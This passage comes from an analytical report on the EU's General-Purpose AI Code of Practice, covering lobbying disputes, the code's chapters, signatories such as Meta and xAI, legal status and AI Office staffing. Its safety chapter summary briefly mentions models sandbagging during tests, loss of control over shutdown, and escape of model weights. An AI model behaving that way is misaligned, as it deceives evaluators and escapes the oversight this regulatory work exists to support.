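- The final version, of 10 July 2025, has 12 commitments, ten of them only for systemic-risk models. Marcelin and Apraxine (2025), in *The European Union's AI code of practice*, count 40 measures under these commitments.

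The final text came ten weeks after the legal deadline and 23 days before the providers' duties began.

### Complaints about access and about the choice of risks

From 23 October 2024, the AI Office invited developers to separate workshops with the chairs at each stage of the drafting. *Coded for Privileged Access*, an investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory and the German campaign group LobbyControl, found 15 US companies on the invitation list, nearly half of the total. The roughly 350 other organisations attended large online meetings in which they could not unmute themselves. They submitted questions beforehand through a voting tool, and the Office normally considered the ten most popular. Civil-society groups got their own workshop only after the third draft, and a participant said the organisers told them that only minor changes were still possible.

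Corporate Europe Observatory campaigns against corporate lobbying, and some of its sources are anonymous, but the Commission itself had announced the developers' workshops and explained that developers were the code's main addressees. Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesperson, responded to the criticism in *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice* (Kroet, 2025), saying that nobody had received favourable treatment and that everyone could contribute by the same routes. This is hard to accept given those workshops. A stronger defence would be that developers knew the most about testing such models, and that a voluntary code needs companies willing to sign it. Google made the opposite complaint, telling the Commission in January 2025 that other participants heavily outweighed the developers.

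Campaigners also objected to the consultants the Commission had hired to support the drafting. One, Wavestone, had won a Microsoft partner award, and another belonged to Accenture, which works with several large developers. Kroet (2025) reported in *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code* that Corporate Europe Observatory and another group had prepared a complaint to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions. The consultants' involvement seems a lesser problem than the workshops because, according to insiders, they organised meetings and summarised comments while the experts wrote the text. Their summaries could still have influenced which comments the experts noticed.

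The last weeks of drafting raised a more serious question of fairness because, if the reports are right, some companies could still object to the text when others could not. Nemitz and Oueslati (2025) wrote in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* that the Commission had shown the latest text only to a few leading US companies. After publication, a group of members of the European Parliament made a similar complaint, reported by Andrews in *European Commission receives final version of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Most developers had reportedly seen the full final draft, while Parliament had no say on late changes that removed some public transparency and weakened the rules on risk.

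The dispute about the content was mainly over which risks a developer must assess. Google and Microsoft both argued, in identical words, that assessing large-scale illegal discrimination should be optional, and the third draft moved it to the optional list. The timing suggests that the lobbying worked but does not prove it. Members of the European Parliament called the narrowing of the Act "dangerous, undemocratic" in a letter of March 2025, according to ANSA's *Draft code on AI models biased in favor of Big Tech* (2025). The 5Rights Foundation's *Joint letter on behalf of Civil Society participants in the EU's Code* (2025) rejected the argument that companies building products on a model are better placed to deal with some of these risks. It argued that the Act requires a model's provider to assess every systemic risk, whatever duties others have.

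The Act gave the developers a legal argument, because it defines a systemic risk as one specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models. Someone can build a biased recruitment tool on a small, old model, so discrimination is arguably not that kind of risk. The counterargument is that one biased model can affect decisions in thousands of companies at once.

The final text is a compromise. Signatories must consider discrimination and threats to privacy, democracy and the environment when they list the risks their model might create, but each company then decides whether any of these is systemic for its own model. Brando Benifei, one of Parliament's lead negotiators on the AI Act, said that he and his colleagues had secured important provisions on fundamental rights. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group for technology companies, said the code was still too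 prescriptive and went beyond the Act.

### The Transparency and Copyright chapters

These two chapters apply to every provider of a general-purpose model, and each contains a single commitment. Under the Transparency chapter, the provider fills in a Model Documentation Form and keeps it up to date. It must keep the documentation for at least ten years (Jones Day, *EU AI Act European Commission Publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, 2025). The provider gives companies that build on the model the information they need, and gives the AI Office its part only on request.

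The form may require less than the Act, which makes providers document the energy used in developing a model. The code allegedly allows exemptions in some circumstances. The European Ombudswoman opened an inquiry on 19 February 2026 after a complaint from a member of the European Parliament, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Ombudswoman opened inquiry into possible discrepancies*.

BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* summarises the five measures in the Copyright chapter. A provider must keep a copyright policy, collect only works it can lawfully access, respect notices from authors who do not want their work mined, try to stop its model from reproducing protected works, and give copyright holders a contact for complaints. The provider's web crawlers, the programs that collect text from websites, may not bypass paywalls.

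The crawlers must also obey robots.txt, a file in which a website lists the pages that crawlers should leave alone. Marcelin and Apraxine report that copyright holders consider it inadequate, because its designers did not have AI training in mind, but have not agreed on a replacement. The drafts also became milder. An early version required "copyright due diligence" on third-party data, while the third draft asked only for reasonable efforts to obtain information about that data.

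### The Safety and Security chapter

The third chapter applies only to systemic-risk models. The chairs and vice-chairs wrote it for about 5 to 15 companies, according to their statement on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, which reproduces the full text. They warned that the threshold of 10^25 operations could soon cover hundreds of models and urged the Commission to update it. Some of the chapter's requirements would be burdensome for a company far from the frontier, although small and medium-sized companies may write less detailed reports.

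#### Planning ahead and finding the risks

Under Commitment 1, a company writes a Safety and Security Framework, its general plan for managing systemic risks across all its models. The framework describes when the company will test a model during training, which results would call for stronger protection, and who is responsible. It also estimates when the company will build a model more dangerous than any it has now. The company gives the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of approving the framework, and reviews it at least once a year. METR, a non-profit that tests advanced models, shows what such a document might look like for an imaginary developer in its *Example Safety and Security Framework* (2025).

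Commitment 2 is to identify the systemic risks of each model. The company compiles its own list of possible risks to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. Whatever is on that list, it must also assess four risks:

- **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm:** the model could make it much easier to carry out an attack with such weapons, or make an attack or accident much worse.
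- **Loss of control:** people could lose the ability to direct, change or shut down the model.
- **Cyber offence:** the model could enable large, sophisticated attacks on computer systems, including those that run critical infrastructure.
- **Harmful manipulation:** the model could distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or important decision-makers.

For each risk, the company writes scenarios of how the harm could occur. Under Commitment 3, it then analyses the risk by gathering outside information, such as incident records and expert opinion, and testing the model with state-of-the-art methods. These include human uplift studies, which measure how much better people perform a dangerous task with the model's help. Testers must bring out the model's full abilities, at least to the level that a likely attacker could reach. They must also guard against sandbagging, in which a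 model performs worse than it can because it is being tested.

Finally, the company estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be, and it monitors the model after release. The estimate can be a number or a word such as "moderate". Allowing words is reasonable where nobody has good data, but the Office will find it hard to compare one company's "moderate" with another's.

#### Deciding whether a risk is acceptable

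Commitment 4 is the most important, because in it a company promises to go ahead with a model only if its systemic risks are acceptable. To decide, the company divides each of the four risks into tiers based on what a model can do. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must lie above the model's current abilities. For example, a company might set a tier for biological weapons at the point where a model can guide a person with no laboratory training through producing a known virus. It must explain which protections would make a model at that tier acceptable, and leave a safety margin for errors in its tests. If the risk is too high, the company must add protections and assess the model again, and hold back, restrict or withdraw the model as necessary.

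Each signatory sets its own risk tiers and decides what level of risk is acceptable. Two signatories could therefore reach different conclusions about equally dangerous models and both follow the code. The AI Office can challenge a company's reasoning, but the code sets no common risk limit for it to apply.

#### Protecting the public and the model

Commitment 5 covers safety measures, which limit the harm a model can do. The company can filter dangerous material out of the training data, train the model to refuse certain requests, screen its answers, or release it first to vetted users. The code lets the company choose its measures but requires them to be strong enough to withstand attempts to get round them.

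Commitment 6, on security, requires each company to protect its models against theft and leaks. The company must name the attackers it intends to keep out, including at least dishonest employees and outside groups comparable to about ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million to spend. This minimum does not name foreign states, which have far larger budgets, but a company must also prepare for any other attackers it expects. A model is exempt if it is less capable than one that anybody can download.

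#### Reports, responsibilities and records

Commitment 7 requires a company to send the Office a Model Report before placing a model on the EU market. The report describes the model, explains why the company considers the risks acceptable, states what would overturn that conclusion, and outlines how the company plans to develop the model over the next six months. It also contains all relevant test results, with at least five random examples of the model's inputs and outputs from each evaluation, so that officials can judge the results for themselves. The company may redact the report only where national security law requires it. For its most capable models, the company must generally send an updated report every six months if the model has changed.

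In Commitment 8, companies agree to assign responsibility for systemic risk at every level, from the board to the people who run the tests. A company can meet this partly by giving the job of monitoring risk to an executive who does not also run research or products. It must also promote a healthy risk culture. One sign of this is not retaliating against staff who report dangers to the authorities.

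Under Commitment 10, the company keeps technical records for at least ten years. It also publishes summaries of its framework and Model Reports, but only if publication is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks, so the public may learn much less than the Office does.

#### Reporting serious incidents

Commitment 9 sets deadlines for telling the Office, and national authorities where relevant, about serious incidents. The deadlines run from when the company becomes aware of its model's involvement, which may be long after the incident. The company must report even if it only has reasonable grounds to suspect that its model directly or indirectly led to the harm.

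| Result of the incident | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft or escape of the model's weights | 5 days |
| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights | 15 days |

The first report covers what happened, who was harmed, how the model was involved and how the company has responded. The company can add the root cause later. It must send updates on an unresolved case at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. A report is not an admission of wrongdoing, which should make companies less reluctant to send one early.

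### One model from training to an incident

For a hypothetical Californian signatory about to train its first systemic-risk model, the table shows the latest dates on which the AI Office would receive something, ignoring public holidays.

| Date | What happens | What the AI Office receives |
|---|---|---|
| 4 January 2027 | The company decides on a training run of more than 10^25 operations | Nothing yet |
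| 18 January | The two-week period under the AI Act ends | Notification that the model will meet the threshold |
| 15 February | The company approves its framework, four weeks after the notification | Nothing yet |
| 22 February | Five business days have passed | The full framework |
| March to May | The company trains and tests the model | Nothing, unless the Office asks |
| 1 June | The company releases the model in the EU | The Model Report, or an interim version |
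| 22 June | Fifteen business days have passed since release | The full Model Report, if the first was interim |
| 6 September | The company learns that attackers used the model to wreck the control systems of a power network | Nothing yet |
| 8 September | The company is still investigating | The first incident report |
| 6 October | The company is still fixing the problem | An intermediate report |
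| 20 October | The company resolves the incident | Nothing yet |
| 19 December | Sixty days have passed | The final report, with the root cause |

The company doesn't need the Office's permission to release the model on 1 June. It may send an interim report only if the Office considers it to be acting in good faith. That report has to justify the decision to release but need not include the test results, so the Office might not see them until three weeks after the public starts using the model. Officials who want to examine a model before its release have to ask for information or rely on the informal dialogues with companies.

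The company would probably also have to revise its Model Report, because the incident would undermine the report's argument that the risks were acceptable. The code sets no fixed deadline for this, only "a reasonable amount of time". But if the company changes the model in response, it must complete a new assessment before releasing the changed version.

### External evaluators

A company that tests its own model has an interest in good results. The code therefore requires independent external evaluators to test each systemic-risk model as well, with two exceptions.

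A company can skip this step if the model is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one. For example, a smaller, cheaper version of a model that has already passed a full assessment qualifies if it scores no higher on tests of general and dangerous abilities, apart from minor differences, and the company foresees no materially different way for it to cause harm. This saves scarce evaluators from repeating work. But a company can also compare the new model to one that was on the market before the code was published, even if no outsider ever assessed that older model, unless the company has reasonable grounds to believe the older model's risks are unacceptable.

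The second exception applies if the company cannot find a qualified evaluator. The company must have started looking early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days. It must also explain the failure in its Model Report and allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risks are acceptable. Since very few organisations can test frontier models, companies could come to rely on this exception often. It also gives them little reason to help new evaluators enter the field.

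Evaluators need suitable access and enough time, which the code considers to be at least 20 business days for most risks. Where necessary, they should be able to see the model's internal workings and use a version with the fewest safeguards, because a refusal can hide a dangerous ability. After release, the company must also give a suitable number of independent evaluators free access to the model's most capable version, unless the model counts as similarly safe. The company may not take legal action against evaluators who follow the rules and publish what they find, and it can normally delay publication by no more than 30 business days.

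The code leaves open exactly who counts as qualified and independent. An evaluator needs expertise in the risk, experience in testing models and good information security. It must also have no financial, operational or management dependence on the company. Yet the company chooses the evaluator and may pay it, and the code does not specify how much income from one developer makes an evaluator dependent. (The rule in the implementing regulation that looks at contracts over the previous 12 months covers only experts appointed by the Commission.)

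In 2026 the AI Office began to make these criteria more precise. According to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, experts from 19 of the 20 organisations the Office selected took part in an online workshop on 15 July. The Office proposed a system for scoring evaluators on their qualifications and independence. Participants generally welcomed it but asked for clarifications, and some suggested how to score financial and management independence. The Office published its response on 21 October and described it as its current view, which may change. Until the Office settles the criteria, a company that hires an evaluator cannot be sure that the Office will trust the results.

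### The code's legal status

On 1 August 2025, the day before the duties began, the Commission and the AI Board found the code adequate, which means they accept it as a way to show compliance with Articles 53 and 55. Paul, Weiss' *EU Commission Publishes Its Code of Practice for General Purpose AI* explains that the code remains voluntary and creates no legal duties beyond those in the Act. The Commission concentrates on whether a signatory keeps its commitments, which should reduce the company's paperwork and legal uncertainty. A company may sign only some of the chapters, but it then loses this advantage for the chapters it leaves out.

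Following the code is not "conclusive evidence" that a provider complies with the AI Act, according to the text on the Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer*. The Commission could therefore find that a signatory had carried out every measure and still broken the Act, perhaps because its tests missed an obvious danger. A signatory that breaks a commitment has not necessarily broken the law either, and the Commission can fine it only for an infringement listed in Article 101. In practice, though, a signatory that ignores its commitments would have to prove compliance another way.

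Companies that do not sign the code can use other methods, but they must show from the start that these meet the Act's requirements. Nemitz and Oueslati expect this to take considerable effort. They also predict that US courts could treat a refusal to follow the code as negligence if a model causes harm. That is speculative, since a California judge does not have to adopt a voluntary European code as the standard of care.

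For the first year, the Office promised not to treat a signatory as having broken the Act just because it had yet to carry out every commitment, according to the European Commission. This leniency ended on 2 August 2026.

The Commission can also give the code "general validity" within the EU through an implementing act, a form of secondary legislation. Marcelin and Apraxine explain that a committee of experts from the member states could reject the draft act by qualified majority. Nemitz and Oueslati argue that general validity would make the code the official way to assess compliance, even for companies that had refused to sign. Harmonised standards, which come from the EU's official standards bodies, will eventually have a stronger effect, because a provider that follows them is legally presumed to comply with the duties they cover.

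### Whether the experts were faster than legislators

The experts took a little over nine months to get from the first plenary to the final text. The AI Act took more than three years from the Commission's proposal to its entry into force, but legislators had to decide whether to regulate AI at all and who should do it, while the experts worked within a finished law.

The Digital Omnibus is a better test. The Commission proposed this amending law in November 2025, and *MARLA* (2026), a paper on how regulators learn under the Act, dates it 8 July 2026 in its reference list. That is less than eight months, so the EU can pass a law on AI in less time than the experts took to write the code. But the Omnibus mainly adjusted dates and responsibilities in an existing law, so the legislators did not have to work out how to test whether a model can help make biological weapons. They also faced a deadline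 in August 2026.

The code was ready sooner than formal standards. In August 2025, Marcelin and Apraxine expected the standards to follow only "in a few years". Without the code, providers would have had little more than the general wording of Article 55 to guide them when their duties began.

Leaving the detail until 2024 also produced more up-to-date rules. In September 2024, nine months after the political agreement on the AI Act, OpenAI released its first reasoning model, which works through a problem step by step before it answers. The code covers these models' reasoning and the extra computation they use when they answer. If legislators had written detailed tests into the Act in 2023, they would probably have had to amend it almost immediately.

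The experts saved time partly by letting each company decide how much risk was acceptable, which was the hardest question. A law that did the same could also have been quick to write. Legislators would have needed a majority to set a common limit, and they might have argued about it for years. The experts did not need a majority, but they did need the companies to sign, whereas Parliament can pass a law without their consent. Meta's chief lobbyist threatened to refuse to sign unless the text changed, and Google cast doubt on its own participation.

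The larger gain in speed may come when the code needs revision, because legislators would not have to vote on a new version. CADE's *EU Commission endorses General-Purpose AI Code of Practice as tool for compliance* reports that updates should come at least every two years. The chairs and vice-chairs of the safety groups also wanted a procedure for emergency changes that could take effect at once. Without one, an update could take up to two years, while companies replace their best models every few months.

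## Which developers signed the code and which refused

The code could work only if the large developers signed it, and nearly all the American ones did. On 1 August 2025, the day before the providers' duties began, the Commission announced 26 signatories. They included Amazon, Google, IBM, Microsoft, OpenAI, the French company Mistral AI and the German start-up Aleph Alpha, as Kroet reported in *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code*. By early February 2026 the total had reached 29, according to the newsletter *GPAI Signatory Taskforce*.

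The total has since fallen to 22. The current list, on the European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, has 21 companies that signed all three chapters and one, xAI, that signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Eight names on an earlier version of the list are gone: Accexible, AI Alignment Solutions, Cyber Institute, Euc Inovação Portugal, Humane Technology, Lawise, re-inventa and Virtuo Turing. One company, AI Studio Delta, is new.

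The Commission's page gives no reason for the changes. Its rules allow a signatory to withdraw at any time and even a "potential future provider" to sign, so some of the eight may never have had a general-purpose model on the market. None of the eight is a leading developer, and every frontier developer on the earlier list is still listed.

| Developer | Home country | Chapters signed |
|---|---|---|
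| Amazon | United States | All three |
| Anthropic | United States | All three |
| Google | United States | All three |
| Microsoft | United States | All three |
| OpenAI | United States | All three |
| Mistral AI | France | All three |
| xAI | United States | Safety and Security only |
| Meta | United States | None |
| Alibaba | China | None |
| DeepSeek | China | None |

The other 15 signatories include software firms, start-ups and the Italian telecoms company Fastweb. The Safety and Security chapter probably has little practical effect on most of them, because it applies only to systemic-risk models.

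*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a study of how outsiders could check developers' safety practices, also lists Meta and the Chinese companies as the notable developers that did not sign. Alibaba and DeepSeek have the same legal duties as other developers for any model they place on the EU market. But a fine is a weaker threat to a company with little business in Europe, and both release models that anyone can download and run without their help.

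### Meta's refusal and xAI's partial signature

On 18 July 2025, eight days after the final text came out, Meta announced that it would not sign. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, wrote on LinkedIn that the code created legal uncertainties for developers and contained "measures which go far beyond the scope of the AI Act", according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta Says It Won't Sign EU's AI Code, Calling It Overreach* (2025). He also argued that it could slow AI in Europe and hurt European companies.

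The complaint about scope is partly justified. The code normally requires outside evaluation of systemic-risk models, while Article 55 of the Act requires evaluation only by the provider. But the code is voluntary, and a company that considers external testing excessive can propose another way to comply with the Act.

Kaplan's point about legal uncertainty is weaker, because refusing to sign probably left Meta with more uncertainty than signing would have. Signatories face some uncertainty, since following the code is not conclusive evidence of compliance, but they know which measures the Commission will examine. Meta has to work out for itself what the Commission will accept.

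Elon Musk's xAI was unusual in signing only the safety and security chapter, the longest and most demanding of the code's three. According to the Reuters report *Musks xAI to sign chapter on safety and security in EUs AI*, the company said it supported AI safety but called other parts of the Act and the code "profoundly detrimental to innovation" and the copyright provisions an overreach. Because it rejected the transparency and copyright chapters, xAI must show by other means that it meets the Act's duties in those areas. A partial signature, unlike a flat refusal, shows the Commission which rules a company objects to.

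### Reservations among the companies that signed

Two days before the first list appeared, Google announced in *We will sign the EU AI Code of Practice* that it would sign, but warned that the Act and the code could slow down AI in Europe. It objected in particular to departures from EU copyright law, steps that slow approvals and requirements that expose trade secrets. The worry about approvals is hard to match to the text, because a provider does not need the AI Office's permission to release a model. The worry about trade secrets is easier to understand, since signatories send the Office unredacted safety frameworks.

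An executive at Alphabet, Google's parent company, said in February 2025 that the draft's demands on copyright and third-party testing went too far, according to Volpicelli, Stolton and Nardelli in *Trump administration pressures Europe to ditch AI rulebook*. The final version still covered both subjects, though with milder copyright measures, and Google signed it. Meta, also in February 2025, called the code "unworkable and infeasible" and later refused to sign. The two companies' public criticisms were similar, so the criticisms alone do not explain why only Google signed. Meta may have judged that closer scrutiny would be less of a burden than the commitments.

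Within days of the code's publication, OpenAI said it would sign if the AI Board approved the text unchanged. In its announcement, *The EU Code of Practice and future of AI in Europe*, the company said the code reinforced measures it already took, such as its Preparedness Framework, a 2023 policy for managing its models' most serious risks. Most of the announcement was about business, though. OpenAI used it to launch a European programme covering data centres, schools and government partnerships, and to call for simpler rules for European start-ups. Signing was also a way to win goodwill for a company seeking public contracts in Europe.

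Anthropic gave a similar reason, describing the code's safety frameworks as an extension of its own Responsible Scaling Policy. It asked the EU to keep the rules flexible, noting that it had revised its policy several times in under two years as it learned from using it. It also wanted the Frontier Model Forum to help establish common safety practices and evaluation standards. Anthropic called the Forum a third-party organisation, but Anthropic and other leading developers founded it and belong to it. If the Forum's standards became the usual way to follow the code, these companies would have a large say in how officials judged their compliance.

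### Calls for a pause from European companies and from Washington

Shortly before Meta refused to sign, Mistral and other European AI companies asked the EU to delay the AI Act by two years, and the Commission declined, according to The Decoder's *Meta refuses to sign EU's AI Code of Practice, citing legal uncertainty*. The companies had a reasonable argument about timing, because the code came out so late. Mistral still signed it. Nemitz and Oueslati point out that Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, had argued earlier in 2025 that Europe's main problem was its fragmented market and slow adoption of AI rather than regulation. That view is compatible with asking for more time.

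The US government had tried to stop the code while experts were still writing it. In April 2025, its Mission to the EU sent the Commission and several European governments a letter opposing the draft. *US pressures Europe to ditch AI rulebook* (Volpicelli et al., Bloomberg, 2025) reports, citing people familiar with the letter, that it called the code excessively burdensome and raised concerns about the whole Act. The US government offered to send technical experts to explain its objections. One of those people said that Washington also wanted the EU to suspend the Act's phased introduction until it had dealt with these concerns. The letter is not public, so its exact arguments are unknown, but a Commission spokesperson confirmed that the Commission had received it.

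Some companies hoped for this kind of help. In February 2025 Kaplan said that the new administration was prepared to defend American technology companies and that Meta would make sure the administration understood "what we experience". Others kept negotiating. In May an EU official told Euronews (2025) that American companies were still "very proactive" in the talks and that the change of president had not made them pull back. The official had an interest in making the process look healthy, but the list of signatories published in August supports the claim.

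The Commission neither dropped the code nor delayed the duties for general-purpose models. The US position has not changed since. In October 2026 Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, acknowledged that the US opposed international regulation of AI because it feared harm to innovation. She replied that good regulation builds the trust that innovation depends on, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*.

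The wish to secure American signatures may have weakened the code. Nemitz and Oueslati argue that some people in the EU treated those signatures as the measure of the code's success, partly to calm relations with Washington. Developers could then demand concessions by threatening not to sign. Their argument fits the changes companies obtained during drafting, such as the narrower list of compulsory risks, but the experts may also have found some of the companies' arguments convincing.

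### What signing changes in practice

Someone with the authority to bind the company, such as a senior executive, has to sign the form to signal that the company intends to follow the code. According to the European Commission's *AI Office invites providers to sign the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025), enforcement should be more predictable for signatories because the Commission promises to concentrate on their commitments. Commitments under the code can also reduce a fine under Article 101.

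*Frontier AI Auditing* says that signatories that follow the code receive a "presumption of conformity" with the Act. This overstates the code's effect, because only harmonised standards carry that presumption.

The European Commission suggests that companies that have not signed the code do a gap analysis, comparing their own measures with the code's to explain how their measures satisfy the Act. If Meta tests a model only with its own staff, for example, it would have to explain why this is as good as the external evaluation in the code. The code therefore affects companies that rejected it, which gives some support to Meta's complaint that a voluntary text is extending the law.

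The Commission also warns non-signatories that they may receive more requests for information and for access to their models, at every stage from development onwards. It says it will know less about how they comply and will need more detail, including about later changes to a model. This is a sensible reason to ask more questions, but the extra requests also make refusing to sign more burdensome, and the Commission can adjust that burden by choosing how many to send.

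### The Signatory Taskforce

Signatories can also join the Signatory Taskforce, which is meant to help companies apply the code consistently. The AI Office chairs the group, which first met on 30 January 2026. OpenAI, Google and Microsoft were among the companies that joined, and the group coordinates work on guidance, technical developments and research, according to Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model developers see EU launch task force for code of practice*.

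At its fourth meeting, on 17 July 2026, the AI Office discussed how companies could use information about how people use a model and how it behaves to assess systemic risks after release. The participants also discussed how web crawlers should respect copyright holders' wishes, according to CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency*.

These meetings matter because much of the code depends on how words such as "appropriate" and "sufficient" are interpreted. Officials need to know what is technically possible, and companies need to know what officials expect. But the Office supervises the companies that attend, and they all have reason to prefer a lenient reading. Meta did not sign, so it cannot use these meetings to influence the guidance, even though the Commission may later compare Meta's measures with the code as the Taskforce interprets it.

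### Whether signatories keep their commitments

Outsiders can read companies' published policies but cannot see most of what the companies send to the AI Office, including the full Model Reports. By early December 2026 the Commission had not announced a finding that any signatory had broken its commitments. It had enforced the rules for only four months, so the lack of such a finding is little evidence of how well the companies were complying.

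The published policies have at least begun to follow the code. In May 2026, OpenAI issued a Frontier Governance Framework (OpenAI, 2026) to show how its practices fit both the code and California's law on frontier AI. It covers all four risks that signatories must assess, as well as model reporting, security and incident response. Because the framework also addresses California's law, the EU was only partly responsible for it. OpenAI's *Advancing responsible AI across Europe* (2026) repeated the company's support for the code two days before enforcement began, but this was the company's own account of its conduct.

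*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) scores developers on how much they disclose about their models. Signatories of the code, including xAI, scored 11.2 points higher on average than non-signatories, mostly because they disclosed more about what happens to their models after release. According to the index, Google's Frontier Safety Framework now includes harmful manipulation, a risk the code requires signatories to address.

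That difference does not show that the code made companies more open, because those that already disclosed more may have been more willing to sign. The index report judged that the EU's rules had so far had minimal effect, because the code appeared halfway through work on the index and the Commission could not yet impose penalties. Comparing the same companies' scores before and after August 2026 would be more informative.

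*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) assesses the frameworks of twelve developers against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as nuclear power, aviation and finance. The method can reveal vague promises and missing safeguards, but it measures only what a company has promised in writing. A company could score well and then ignore its own policy under commercial pressure.

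External evaluators could detect that kind of failure, but they depend on the companies for access. *Frontier AI Auditing* reports that developers generally choose whether to take part in evaluations and have considerable power over the terms. It adds that bad publicity after a safety incident may tempt developers to hide information or evaluators to soften their conclusions. The code gives evaluators some protection against this, but only if the company can find a qualified evaluator.

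It is also unclear exactly what some commitments require. On 28 October 2026, nearly three months after enforcement began, the European Commission published *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, a legal study of Commitment 8, which deals with responsibility for risk inside a company. The study distinguishes four jobs: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance that the arrangements work. It includes a detailed checklist for assigning them. A checklist like this makes it easier for officials to compare companies, but a company that assigned these jobs in 2025 had to do so without it.

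In *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs'* (2026), Maria Federica Martino Lena points out that companies partly use their own criteria to decide what "safe" means, which test result is conclusive and when to stop testing. She argues that nobody obliges them to disclose these as decisions, and she proposes a public taxonomy that would make the choices visible without dictating them. Her criticism is slightly too strong for signatories, which must explain to the Office why they consider a model's risks acceptable. But two companies can explain themselves fully and still use criteria so different that officials cannot tell which model is safer.

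### How the Commission has treated Meta

No public evidence so far shows that the Commission has treated Meta more harshly than the signatories. It sent its first information requests to providers of general-purpose models in August 2026. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents such providers, concludes from these requests that the Office expects a company either to have signed the code or to comply with the three chapters in another way. He found the Office very cooperative before its powers began.

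*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, although both had signed the code in full. This suggests that an incident can attract more attention than a missing signature. It does not disprove the Commission's warning to non-signatories, because requests are usually confidential and Meta may have received more of them than is publicly known. Meta also has until August 2027 to bring any models it had on the EU market before August 2025 into compliance.

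Meta refused to sign the code in 2025, but the European Commission lists it as a signatory of a separate 2026 code on the transparency of AI-generated content, along with Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. Its refusal therefore seems to have been about the contents of the 2025 code, or the politics around it, rather than a policy of never signing EU codes.

### What the American signatures prove

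All the leading American developers except Meta signed at least part of the code, a few months after the US government had tried to stop it. Evidently the White House's displeasure did not outweigh the benefits of signing. But the pressure was mild, because the government did not forbid them to sign or threaten to punish them for it.

Even a company that disliked the Act as much as Meta did could have had good reason to sign the code. Articles 53 and 55 bind every provider on the EU market, so refusing to sign exempted no company from its duties. The code was one of two ways to comply, and the Commission had promised lighter supervision to companies that chose it. The signatures therefore do not show that the companies would have accepted oversight voluntarily.

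At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, developers including Meta, OpenAI and Google promised to publish safety frameworks. No law backed these promises, and no regulator had the power to check whether the companies kept them. Meta later refused to sign the EU's code, which comes with checks by a regulator. One company's refusal does not establish a general rule, and the EU's code is also far more detailed than the Seoul promises. Still, the refusal is a reason to doubt that companies that sign unsupervised promises will also accept supervision.

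The companies have also agreed only to the 2025 text. When the AI Office updates the code, it will have to invite them to sign the new version. If that version set a common limit on acceptable risk, for example, a developer could decline to sign and comply with the Act by other means. The Office would then have to decide how far to relax the limit to keep the developer's signature.

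## Staffing the Office as its mandate grew

AI Office staff have to read what each company sends and judge whether its reasoning is sound, whether or not the company has signed the code. When the Commission's powers began in August 2026, the two units that do this work, Regulation and Compliance and AI Safety, had 71 people between them, according to Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*. That is about half of the AI Office's staff.

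### Staff numbers from 2023 to 2026

Some published figures cover the whole Office and others only the people who enforce the AI Act. A few include posts that nobody had yet filled. The main figures, in order of date, are these:

- **December 2023:** The Commission promised 80 additional staff for the AI Act, as Voss (2024), in *Getting serious about AI rules*, later recalled. Axel Voss is a German member of the European Parliament who took part in the negotiations on the Act.
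- **May 2024:** Early plans had been for an Office of about 100 people. By now the Commission intended to employ 140, Eunews (2024) reported.
- **December 2024:** The Office had about 85 staff, but only about 30 of them worked on implementing the Act, by Voss's count.
- **Mid-2025:** The total had passed 100, according to data.europa.eu.
- **Autumn 2025:** The Office had more than 125 staff and planned to recruit another 35 by the end of the year, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*. The European Commission's page about the Office also gives the figure of 125.
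- **June 2026:** Henna Virkkunen told a member of Parliament that the Office employed more than 140 people, over 40 of them in the AI Safety unit, Agence Europe reported.
- **July 2026:** A Commission official gave a total of 145, with 34 people in Regulation and Compliance and 38 in AI Safety, according to Soares. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, gave a slightly lower figure for the unit that evaluates models.

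The Office took about two years to reach the size planned in May 2024. It missed its target for the end of 2025, which would have brought it to about 160 staff. The AI Safety unit's reported headcount fell slightly between June and July 2026, perhaps because a few people left or because the counts treat temporary staff differently.

Probably fewer than 38 officials can examine a frontier model themselves. Virkkunen replied that a majority had technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity, so the number may be as low as about 20. But the unit has few companies to watch. The experts who wrote the code expected its safety chapter to apply to about 5 to 15 companies, which gives the unit between two and eight people for each.

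On 30 July 2026, Soares reported that the Commission had only proposed 38 additional posts for the Office and that they depended on the EU's budget for 2027. Parliament and the Council have to adopt that budget before the end of 2026, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission presents draft budget plan for 2027*. The posts were therefore still a proposal when the Associated Press reported on 31 July that the EU was expanding the Office with 38 more people, in ABC News' *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026). They are separate from the 38 people already in the AI Safety unit.

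The European Commission's *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026) invited applications by 8 September for about 40 openings in the two enforcement units during 2027. The Commission reserved the right to postpone or cancel the recruitment if funding did not become available.

### Why hiring was slow

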